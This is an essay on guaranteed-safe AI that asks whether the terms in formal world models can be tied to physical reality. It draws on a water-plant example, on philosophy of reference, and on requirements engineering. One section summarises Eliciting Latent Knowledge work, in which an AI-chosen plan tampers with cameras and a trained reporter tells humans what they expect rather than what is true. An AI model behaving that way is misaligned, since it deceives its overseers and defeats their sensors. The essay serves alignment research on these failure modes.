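# Whether formal world models can tie specification terms to physical reality in guaranteed-safe AI

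## The three components and the missing link to the world

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and described the three components its members share. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states formally which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification, taking the world model as given. The paper, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is a position paper and research agenda with no working system yet.

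Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million of public money, according to its *Funded projects* web page. The programme aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and the machinery that software controls. Part of the work is to develop a shared language for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates.

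A proof of this kind is about the model. It applies to a real water plant or a real road only if the model's terms, such as "pressure" or "person present", refer to the intended things and those things behave as the model predicts. Much of the argument over GS AI is about whether anyone can establish that link.

### From outputs to outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. Human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, and then the figure would no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee with written assumptions that a regulator can dispute. In operation, the AI system can remain a black box, while the verifier checks each output and lets it through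 to the world only if it meets the specification.

Suppose a town lets an AI controller dose the chlorine at its water plant. (This plant and its rules are invented, but water supply is first on the paper's list of infrastructure that GS AI might secure.) A rule about outputs could forbid any command to pump more than 20 litres of chlorine solution an hour, and a verifier could check it from the controller's commands alone. But the townspeople care about what comes out of the tap, and a dose that is harmless on a busy morning may be far too strong at night, when little water moves through the pipes. To prove anything about the tap water, the verifier also needs a description of the flow, the pipes and how chlorine decays.

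"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for specifications about outcomes. It notes that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. The paper also calls for *predicates*, formal terms that are true or false of a state, for quantities that nobody observes directly, and even for counterfactual ones, such as how a group of wise people would have judged an outcome.

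An outcome rule is harder to define than an output rule because its terms refer to chlorine, taps and people rather than to things inside the computer. Designers can decide what each bit in the computer stands for, but they can't decide what chlorine, taps and people are.

### Definition B.1

The paper's appendix gives the framework in symbols, using three sets: S, the states the world can be in; A, the actions the AI system can take; and O, the observations it can receive. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. A star marks finite sequences of any length. The appendix uses this notation to define four objects.

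- A policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). This is the AI system. It takes the history of observations and actions plus the latest observation, and gives out probabilities for the next action. Π is the set of all policies.
- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action, and gives out a set of probability distributions, each over pairs of an observation and a next state. M is the set of all world models.
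- A safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0,1]. It takes a policy and a world model, and gives out a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V_ψ : Π × M → P([0,1]). It is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and gives out a set of values, for instance an interval. It may also run indefinitely and produce better and better estimates.

A GS AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ in which V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

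If the set of distributions in the second item has one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it has several, the modeller does not say which is right, and a worst-case guarantee has to hold for each of them. Using several distributions is meant to represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to the alternatives.

For the water plant, let C be the subset of S in which the predicate "chlorine at the tap is below 4 mg/L" is true. A natural choice of ψ(π, m) is the lowest probability, across everything m allows, that the plant stays inside C for the next 24 hours. If the verifier returns the interval [0.9999, 1], the controller keeps the predicate true in the model with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent.

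The specification takes a policy and a model as arguments, and the model takes a state and an action. No part of ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ maps a physical situation, such as the condition of a water plant, to a member of S. Only actions and observations are connected to the world. Wires and driver software turn an element of A into a voltage at a pump, and a reading from a chlorine analyser into an element of O. Even the policy does not take a state as input, only the record of what it has observed and done.

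The tuple also has no separate entry for a starting state. Someone has to declare that the plant is now in s₀ and build this into ψ or the model. To do so, they must already know which member of S corresponds to the physical plant. A footnote in the paper comes close to this point with the concession that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans, for example, depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data.

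Any formal definition would leave the same gap, because sets and functions cannot contain a chlorine tank, so it would be unfair to call the gap an oversight. The definition does show where work outside the mathematics is needed. In research on cyber-physical systems, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) relies on explicit assumptions to carry a guarantee from the model to the deployed system.

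### Four questions about one plant

In this example, the controller has three rules. Chlorine at the tap must stay below 4 mg/L. The controller must not vent chlorine gas into the pump enclosure while a worker is inside. It must not give the network an extra-strong cleaning dose unless the operator has authorised it. Each rule can fail to protect the town in four different ways.

*Binding* is the link between a formal term and the real thing it is meant to refer to. Suppose the modellers wrote "chlorine at the tap" but fitted the variable to an analyser on the plant's outlet pipe, and a booster station two kilometres downstream adds more chlorine. The model may predict the analyser's readings perfectly, but the variable describes water at the outlet instead of the tap. "A worker is in the enclosure" might be true in the model exactly when the door has read a badge going in and none coming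 out, so the model would miss a worker who left their badge in a locker. "The operator has authorised this" might track a click on a confirmation box, which a colleague could make at an unlocked terminal.

*Fidelity* is how well the model's predictions about those things match what happens. Suppose the variable does stand for chlorine at the tap, but the engineers estimated the decay rate in summer. Chlorine lasts longer in cold water, so in January its level at the taps exceeds the limit. Even if the badge problem is solved, the model might assume that anyone in the enclosure leaves within two minutes of an alarm, but an injured worker does not. For the authorisation rule, the model might assume that operators refuse risky requests, but a tired operator approves them all.

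Robotics provides a clear example of a model's infidelity to the world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for physical machines, describes an agent that used a simulation to develop a program for plugging in a charger. There was no doubt about which object "plug" referred to, but the program failed every trial on a real robot arm because it did not grasp the plug.

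Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to discount a guarantee for this kind of error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can fall sharply over long periods. If ε is one in a million and each step is a minute, it drops to about 59 per cent over a year. Estimating ε also requires comparing predictions with what happens in the world, which is possible only after the terms have been tied to physical things.

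*Specification adequacy* means that the specification, read exactly as its writers intended, captures what people want prevented. A controller that adds no chlorine keeps every tap below 4 mg/L but leaves the town with contaminated water, even though each term means what it should and the model predicts everything correctly. The enclosure rule covers workers but not a visiting inspector. The third rule requires the operator's authorisation but does not require that the operator know how strong the dose will be.

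The last possible source of error is the proof. A bug could make the verifier miss a run in the model where two dosing commands arrive within the same second and the level at the tap reaches 5 mg/L. It could also miss a run where the controller vents gas a moment after a badge registers at the door, or one where the controller treats yesterday's authorisation as today's. These errors are the most tractable, since a second checker can find them without anyone visiting the plant. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

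Finding proofs has also become much easier since their paper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. But these properties concern what a processor does with its memory, so proving them hardly tests whether terms can be bound to the physical world. Results are worse when the starting point is ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, finds that automatic translation into formal language produces mostly correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A verifier can then produce a valid proof of a statement nobody intended.

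The closest published parallel to these four questions is a set of three gaps that Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. The *requirement gap* is between written requirements and what stakeholders want, and the *model gap* is between the assumed environment and the real one. The *evaluation gap* opens when an evaluator accepts a program that breaks the requirements on some run the model allows. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can in general certify that the other two are closed in an open and changing world. They allow exceptions for bounded cases, such as an 8-bit adder under fixed Boolean semantics whose only requirement is to return the right sum, but the gaps can reopen once timing or temperature matters.

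Their model gap covers both binding and fidelity. Combining the two may do little harm for software, but in the water plant they need different repairs. A wrong decay rate is a fidelity problem that calls for more measurements. If the binding is wrong and the variable tracks the outlet pipe, more measurements from the outlet analyser will only improve the model's predictions about that pipe.

### Where the two scales place the link

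Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models and specifications by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". A high ranking is therefore little indication of how likely an approach is to succeed.

Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human domain experts to audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example by using rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research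 Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

The specification scale runs from Level 0, which has no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 1 relies on human judges, and Level 2 uses natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the chlorine rule. Level 4 uses logic at the top and neural networks underneath, which supply "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". Level 5 assembles specifications from parts that AI writes and humans audit, and Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand.

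Specification Level 4 is the only level on either scale whose description mentions binding. Specification Level 6 replaces the neural network with human-readable formulas, which is a real gain, but someone must still tie the basic terms in those formulas to what they refer to. World-model Level 4 does not provide that connection either, because the paper defines a sound abstraction as a relation between two mathematical state spaces, one detailed and one coarse.

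At Level 3, a good auditor would sometimes catch a bad binding, but a model with a bad binding can look entirely in order. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that language models would write world models as programs, and Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games from descriptions, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checks, for instance, that the model runs and that its probabilities add up to one. Only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own reference model.

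The figure somewhat overstates the failure. The comparison ignores differences in naming, but it can still penalise a model for splitting one state into two, which may be a legitimate way to describe the same game. However, the test was favourable in one respect, because there was a reference model to compare with. For a game, a reference model can settle the matter because the author decides the rules. A reference model of the water plant would be another formal object, and someone would still have to specify which physical water its term "chlorine at the tap" refers to.

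## What proof and data leave undetermined about a term's meaning

The dispute over whether proofs apply to the physical world is much older than GS AI. In 1985, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith spoke at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The US Defense Department was then spending many millions of dollars on methods for proving programs correct. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that people could not sleep more easily even if every program in the new weapons systems had such a proof.

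### The moon over Thule

Smith's main example, which he took from press reports, is a false alarm. On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the station was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The station's radar signals were bouncing off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. When staff first recognised the problem, they tried to override the system but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

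Smith's argument has three premises.

1. A proof of correctness relates a program to a specification. Both are formal descriptions, and programmers write both in the terms of some model.
2. Model theory, the branch of logic behind program verification, covers how descriptions relate to a model. It does not cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith knew of no other theory that did.
3. Every model leaves things out, but a computer that is plugged in acts on the whole world, including whatever the model omits.

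He concludes that a proof cannot assure anyone that a system will do what they intend. He wants computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because their proofs show only that two formal objects agree.

Smith gives a small example of a program that provably meets its specification but doesn't do what the programmer intended. The specification asks for two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and its proof is valid. This is a failure of specification adequacy, because the programmer forgot to exclude 1. The failure at Thule, where the system mistook radar echoes from the moon for approaching missiles, was different. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would have given no reason to expect it, because the model was too simple. One could call this a failure of fidelity, since the model did not include the moon.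 It was also a failure of binding, because the system in effect treated "missiles approaching" as true whenever it received radar echoes of a certain kind.

Smith says simulation doesn't help here because a simulation is another product of the model. Acting in the world sometimes helps, as when a robot reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses force sensors to find out whether the wheel was where its model predicted. But a system can learn this way only if it has adequate sensors, has some ability to revise its model, and makes mistakes small enough to recover from. A missile defence system would need a realistic trial to learn this way, and Smith hoped it would never get one.

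### Ladkin's reply

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin accepts that many systems are like this but denies that all are. He thinks Smith conflates two things that people call models. One is a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects. The other is like arithmetic about five oranges in a bowl. If the philosopher Penelope Maddy is right that people can perceive the number in the bowl, this arithmetic is inference about the world itself. A description can also leave things out without being false. Whether "my jacket is red" is true doesn't depend on the jacket's size.

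Ladkin also borrows George Berkeley's objection to John Locke. On the usual reading, Locke thought that people perceive only their ideas of things. Berkeley objected that they could then never check whether an idea resembled its object. Similarly, if engineers had access to a water main only through a facsimile, they couldn't tell whether the facsimile was good. If they can tell, they must have some access to the main itself, so in at least some cases they could write the specification about the main rather than about a facsimile.

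He adds two ways to extend what can be proved. If the specification is "either the hardware has failed or the property holds", a broken circuit board no longer makes it false. For systems with human operators, the specification can state what the system does if the operators follow their instructions.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no system can ever be proved to do what people want, but Ladkin's best cases are programs that do pure mathematics, and the reply is less useful for the water plant. Ladkin lists Smith's drug dispenser and the missile warning system among the cases where nobody can establish precisely how well the system matches its users' intentions, and he calls requirements the logical weak point. A controller that doses chlorine is much like one that doses drugs. Nobody can see that a glass of water contains 4 mg/L of chlorine the way they can see that a bowl contains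 five oranges. The statement "either the probe has failed or the tap water is below the limit" is also true whenever the probe has failed, even if the whole town is drinking water that is over the limit.

Berkeley's point still matters because it suggests how the model could be linked to the pipe, which requires someone who can examine both.

The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), had already taken a position between the two. He describes a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people forget the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it models. Usually nobody can prove that a model fits, but evidence can justify a good deal of confidence, as it does elsewhere in applied mathematics. Barwise thought that models of computers were better supported than most, but that a computer's users and surroundings were far harder to model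 than the solar system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This seems right as a reply to people who would rather rely on testing, since tests rest on assumptions too. But the equations of a model can include any amount of uncertainty about how fast chlorine decays and still leave implicit the assumption that a certain variable stands for chlorine.

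### Renaming every state

Barwise suggests that a good model's crucial features should map to features of the world in a way that preserves their structure, at least in normal circumstances. But there may be many such mappings.

Let m and ψ be the world model and specification from Definition B.1, and let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of the states in S. Applying σ to every state in m, including the starting state, gives a new model m′. If action a in state s leads to observation o and next state t with probability p in m, then in m′ the same action in σ(s) leads to o and σ(t) with probability p. If ψ measures the chance of staying inside a safe set C, the relabelled specification ψ′ measures the chance of staying inside σ(C), the set of relabelled safe states.

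Each run of m corresponds to exactly one run of m′, with the same actions, observations and probability. The original run stays in C exactly when the relabelled run stays in σ(C). The policy π behaves the same way in m and m′, because it takes only observations and actions as input. So ψ′(π, m′) = ψ(π, m) for every policy, and substituting the new labels line by line turns any proof about the original into a proof about the relabelled version.

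Suppose a state of the water plant is a pair of numbers, chlorine at the tap and fluoride at the tap, and σ swaps them. After the swap, the limit of 4 mg/L applies to the second number, and the verifier returns the same interval as before. A name like "tap_chlorine" helps human readers, but replacing it with x₁ or x₂ changes nothing in the proof, so someone who had only the proof could not work out which number was the chlorine.

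Renaming everything in a model consistently is harmless, but it matters because it supports the first premise of an argument about meaning.

1. The verdict on a policy depends only on the structure of m and ψ.
2. The same structure can fit many different sets of things in the world.
3. So neither the verdict nor the proof can determine which things the terms refer to.

In *Models and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1980) argues that measurements cannot rule out the wrong sets of things as what a word refers to. Theoretical constraints on reference come from everything people believe, and operational constraints come from everything they observe. Putnam uses results from model theory to show that many interpretations satisfy both, even given a complete list of the probabilities of all observable results of all possible actions. His simplest illustration assigns the word "cat" to dogs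 and the word "dog" to cats. With matching changes to every other word, all of science and all observations fit as well as before.

This requires little mathematics. The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a structure-preserving copy of a model satisfies the same theories as the original, and that the world can supply such a copy as long as it contains enough things. This is the renaming argument applied to things in the world instead of states in S.

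Putnam thought the mistake was to imagine a language whose use was fully settled but which still lacked an interpretation; he did not conclude that "cat" fails to refer to cats. On his view, people understand a language by knowing how to check what they say in it, and "we interpret our languages or nothing does". That account may be satisfactory for English speakers, but it doesn't support the hope that a formal model will supply its own interpretation, because the verifier does none of the looking and checking involved in people's use of the word "chlorine".

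### A probe that always reads "low"

*Observational equivalence* poses a more practical danger than confusing fluoride with chlorine, which a proof would allow but people at a real plant are unlikely to do. Two models are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations under every course of action. If two such models disagree about a *latent variable*, a quantity that people infer from observations rather than observe directly, they may also disagree about safety.

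Two models of the water plant give a very small example. In both, chlorine at the tap is either "low", under 4 mg/L, or "high". Each hour the controller either doses or waits, then receives one reading from a chlorine probe. In the first model, the probe works, but organic matter in the pipes uses up every dose. In the second, doses reach the tap, but the probe is stuck.

| Action | Level at the tap, working probe | Reading, working probe | Level at the tap, stuck probe | Reading, stuck probe |
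|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | low | "low" | high | "low" |
| Wait | low | "low" | low | "low" |

Both models start at "low". Suppose the controller doses whenever the last reading was "low", which is sensible if the probe works. Let ψ be the probability that the level stays low for the next 24 hours. ψ is 1 with the working probe and 0 with the stuck probe. Each proof is sound relative to its own model.

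More readings cannot help engineers decide between the two models, because every possible record of doses and readings has the same probability in both. If the engineers begin by thinking the working-probe model nine times as likely as the other, they should still think so after ten years of readings. Comparing predictions with readings during operation would not raise an alarm either, because the predictions would always come true.

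A careful modeller could require the specification to hold in both models. The verifier would then correctly reject this controller. But it would approve only a controller that never doses, so the town would have no disinfection. The precaution also works only if the modeller has thought of stuck probes.

A better response is to have someone take a water sample from the tap after a dose and send it to a laboratory. The model with the working probe predicts that the laboratory will find little chlorine, while the model with the stuck probe predicts a lot. Observational equivalence depends on which actions and observations are available, so adding new ones, as this test does, can end it.

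If the laboratory finds little chlorine, the stuck-probe model is ruled out as it stands, but a longer version still fits: the probe is stuck, the tap water is high in chlorine, and the sample stood in a warm van until most of its chlorine was gone. This version predicts the same readings and laboratory results as the working-probe model, yet ψ is again 0 on one and 1 on the other. Testing the sample at the tap would distinguish these two models but leave another pair, perhaps one involving an expired test kit.

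The surviving rival needs one more thing to go wrong each time, so it should usually become less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how safety engineers calculate this. If two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², so a thousandth becomes a millionth. But independence is a fact about the world, and readings that always agree are no evidence for it. If one technician calibrates both the probe and the test kit against the same bad reference solution, the second instrument adds very little.

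### The diamond in the vault

Sensor failures are not independent at all when something is working to defeat every sensor at once. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI model that predicts what cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People who choose the sequence with the best-looking predicted footage may choose one that tampers with the cameras.

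ARC usually illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. Its *ELK prize results*, about a contest for solutions, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears on the screen. A person who sees only the screen will give the same answer in both worlds when asked whether the diamond is safe. ARC's later article *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility of a fake diamond, in which case even a camera that had not been hacked would show what people hoped to see. This is similar to the spoiled water sample, since a better camera would not fix the problem.

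In the vault example, unlike the water plant one, the AI model may already contain the information that people lack, because predicting footage well may require an internal variable that represents tampering. The problem is to train a "reporter", a component that uses the model's internal state to answer questions about the diamond.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two ways of mapping the AI's model of the world onto a human one. "Direct translation" matches variables in one model with variables in the other. The "human simulator" translates only the observations and then infers the rest as a human would. When the footage is accurate and people judge it correctly, the two give the same answers, so training on those answers favours neither. When someone has hacked the camera, direct translation would give "stolen" and the human simulator would give "safe".

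One strategy in the contest was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. This would penalise the human simulator, whose answers depend only on the observations. But sensitivity alone does not determine what an answer means, because a reporter that swapped "safe" and "stolen" only where the footage looks fine would be equally sensitive. The renaming argument matters in practice here because the training data does not cover the cases where the right and wrong labels differ.

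*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes how this problem affects human values. An AI system might try to learn what somebody wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Suppose one world contains a genocide in a country that none of the pictures show. The person will rank that world equal to a peaceful one that looks the same, although they would much prefer the peaceful one if they knew. They care about a latent variable in their own model of the world. To act on what they care about, the AI system would have to find the corresponding variable in its own model, which may not have one.

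### When the model changes

A term can also lose its referent when a better model replaces an old one. An 1840s specification for a water supply might have required it to give off no miasma, the bad air that many doctors then blamed for disease. A modern model of the water supply has no variable for miasma, yet the people who wrote the rule had a real aim, which was to avoid getting sick.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies this problem for artificial agents. His example is an agent with the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where the programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, its goal is no longer defined.

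De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. He looks for a map φ from states of the new model to probability distributions over states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction. If U gave the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them. He chooses the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other's changes of state and match its sensor readings with the least mismatch. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He also requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the labels of states make no difference.

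He tested it on a corridor. An agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

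The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the goal. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about one half. It's hard to say whether those values are right.

The chlorine probe is a harder case. The working-probe model never leaves "low", so it needs only that one state. An agent that replaces it with the stuck-probe model has to map both new states, "low" and "high", to the old "low". Dangerous water then counts as fine under the translated goal. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and invites others to improve on it. But a faster search would not help here, because the old model has no state for dangerous water.

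### Causes and natural kinds

A common reply to Putnam is that reference depends on causes. On this view, the word "chlorine" refers to chlorine because chlorine, through chemists and their instruments, caused the word's use. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", since the word "causes" also needs an interpretation and has as many possible interpretations as any other word.

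Lewis rejects this move. He argues that if causal connections fix what words refer to, they do so whether or not anyone has described them. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, which is a stronger demand than making sentences about the constraint true. A sceptic can ask what the words in this reply refer to, and then ask the same about the next reply, but Lewis thinks the sceptic can challenge every reply successfully and still be wrong.

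Lewis seems to have the stronger argument here, and engineers already work as he describes. The cable from the probe to the controller connects the two whether or not the model mentions a cable. But a causal connection may link a term to the wrong thing. When the probe works, a reading has a chain of causes, including the chlorine, a current in the sensor and a voltage in the cable, and the causal theory has to specify which of them the term refers to. When the probe is stuck, the fault causes the reading. If "chlorine at the tap" referred to whatever causes the readings, it would then refer to a broken sensor, and the model's hourly values for chlorine would count as correct.

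Lewis prefers a different constraint. He holds that most possible classes of things are arbitrary, while a few reflect real similarities in nature, and he proposes that words refer to the more natural candidates, other things being equal. Naturalness comes in degrees. Physics discovers the most natural properties, while classes such as cats and puddles are less natural and take long chains of definition to reach from those properties. This constraint requires a substantial belief about the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary.

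Requiring terms to refer to natural kinds would rule out some perverse readings of the plant's model, such as one in which "chlorine" means chlorine before noon and fluoride afterwards. It would not help determine whether the chlorine is low or the probe is stuck, since both are ordinary claims about ordinary kinds of thing. Naturalness may even mislead when a rule concerns people. The most natural class near "worker" might be "human being", but the people who wrote the rule may have meant only those on the plant's payroll, who do not form a natural class.

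Putnam and Lewis both deny that a formal theory determines what its own terms refer to. Putnam thinks reference depends on how people use and check their words, while Lewis thinks it depends on facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone states them. On either view, whoever builds a world model needs something beyond its formulas, such as an informal rule for recognising what a term stands for. Requirements engineers call such a rule a designation.

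### What interventions can identify

Another reply, from mathematics, is that under some conditions, acting on a system and watching what changes can reveal its latent variables with very little ambiguity.

Suppose the plant has two probes, each responding to both chlorine and acidity in unknown proportions. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two hidden quantities, measured as deviations from their averages. Assume they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The pair of readings is x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible 2 × 2 matrix whose columns give the probes' responses to each quantity.

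In ordinary operation, the readings reveal only their covariance matrix, AAᵀ. For any rotation R, the matrix AR gives the same covariance matrix, because ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The hidden quantities would then be Rᵀz, different mixtures of chlorine and acidity. Years of readings would therefore leave infinitely many candidates for "chlorine".

Now an engineer makes the dosing more erratic, so that the variance of z₁ rises to 4 and nothing else changes. The new covariance is ADAᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Multiplying it on the right by the inverse of the old covariance gives ADA⁻¹, whose eigenvectors point along the columns of A. The old covariance fixes the lengths of those columns. One intervention has reduced infinitely many candidates to a single pair of quantities, up to order and sign, and the eigenvalue 4 identifies the one the engineer disturbed.

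Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that looks for the causes behind raw data, have proved more general theorems of this kind. Some allow the hidden quantities to influence one another, and some allow the sensors to respond nonlinearly. But they typically require at least one intervention on each hidden quantity, and they leave the order of the quantities and the scale of each undetermined.

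Such results answer Putnam's more extreme scenarios, as long as their assumptions hold. At the water plant, each assumption could fail for ordinary reasons. A stuck probe gives A a row of zeros, so A is no longer invertible and the calculation cannot begin. Tampering changes A during the intervention. The chlorine solution in common use is alkaline, so erratic dosing would also disturb the acidity. An omitted third influence, such as temperature, would upset the results too. Engineers can investigate all of these, but only with evidence beyond the two probes' readings.

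Even when every assumption holds, the theorem yields an unnamed quantity. The engineer calls it "chlorine" because they know what was in the drum connected to the pump. If the supplier had filled the drum with another chemical, the same calculation could still work, and the eigenvector would describe how the probes respond to that chemical.

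## How engineers tie formal terms to phenomena

An engineer who knows what was in the drum has information that is not in the equations. In the 1990s the British software engineer Michael Jackson and the American computer scientist Pamela Zave developed a method for writing such information down. Zave recalls that they wanted to work on formal methods, but felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better. They concluded that requirements concern only the environment, the part of the world around the computer.

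### Ground terms, designations and definitions

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the words that connect a description to what it describes *ground terms*. In his example, a description of human biological relationships may use "mother", "uncle", "niece" and "second cousin", but readers need to understand only three ground terms, "male", "female" and "parent", because formulas define the others from these. A mother is a female parent, and x is a granddaughter of y if x is female and y is a parent of one of x's parents.

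Few ground terms are better than many because each one can be attached to the wrong thing. If "uncle" were a ground term, one reader might count an aunt's husband and another might not, and the formulas would look the same to both. Defining an uncle as a parent's brother excludes the husband, and a reader who wanted to include him can object. Jackson adds that conclusions about the world can't be more accurate than the link between the world and its description, so he advises engineers to choose only ground terms that people can apply reliably.

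Each ground term gets a *designation*, its informal recognition rule. One of Jackson's examples makes "mother" a ground term:

Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y

The left side of a designation is formal, and the right side is ordinary English. Without the word "genetic" on the right side, readers would wonder whether the term covers stepmothers and adoptive mothers. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde compares a designation to an interpretation in logic, except that its terms must stand for things in the real world. In this method, people choose the interpretation and write it down.

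Some everyday words make bad ground terms. Airline staff use the word "flight" routinely, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at once. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, and defines a "trip" as a plane's take-off together with its next landing.

A *definition* of this kind is only an abbreviation, so it can't be false, whereas an *assertion* is a claim about the world and can be. Jackson shows the difference with a warehouse. He defines the expected stock of widgets as the sum of all recorded movements in and out. He designates the actual stock as the number of widgets in the building, which somebody can count. "The actual stock equals the expected stock" is then an assertion, and it becomes false when a thief takes a widget. If the engineers had just defined "stock" as the sum of the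 movements, they could not have expressed the theft in their description.

The water plant's badge rule has the same fault. The modellers defined "a worker is in the enclosure" by badge readings, so a worker who enters without a badge cannot prove the definition wrong. If they had instead designated the phrase as "a living person has any part of their body inside the enclosure", the link between badges and people would be a separate assertion, which that worker's entry would refute.

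### The lift

Jackson calls the computer and its program *the machine*. The machine and the environment can affect each other only through *shared phenomena*, events and states that belong to both. In a lift system, switching on the motor is an event in both the computer and the motor switch. "Sensor 2 is on" is a state of both a bit in the computer's memory and a device in the lift shaft. The position of the car is not shared, and neither is the departure of a passenger who tires of waiting and takes the stairs.

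The building's owner cares about the car, which has to come to the right floor and stop there. Jackson lists four facts about the environment that let the machine bring this about, among others he leaves out:

- Once the motor is running with its polarity set upwards, the car begins to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can only travel vertically, from each floor to the next.
- A floor's up-sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inch above it.
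- When the motor stops during a climb, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The machine sets the polarity, starts the motor, waits for the sensor at the chosen floor to come on and then stops the motor. When the sensor comes on, the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. If the motor stops at once, the car rises another 8 inches and halts a quarter of an inch short. If passengers can tolerate a step of a quarter of an inch either way, the car can travel up to half an inch before the machine stops the motor. A car rising at 40 inches a second covers that distance in an eightieth of a second, so the argument holds only if the machine's delay is no longer than that.

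The argument also needs the assumption that the sensor is off when the car is anywhere else in the shaft. The fact already stated lets us infer the sensor's state from the car's position, but the machine has to infer the car's position from the sensor's state. If the sensor were always on, that fact would still hold, but the lift would not work.

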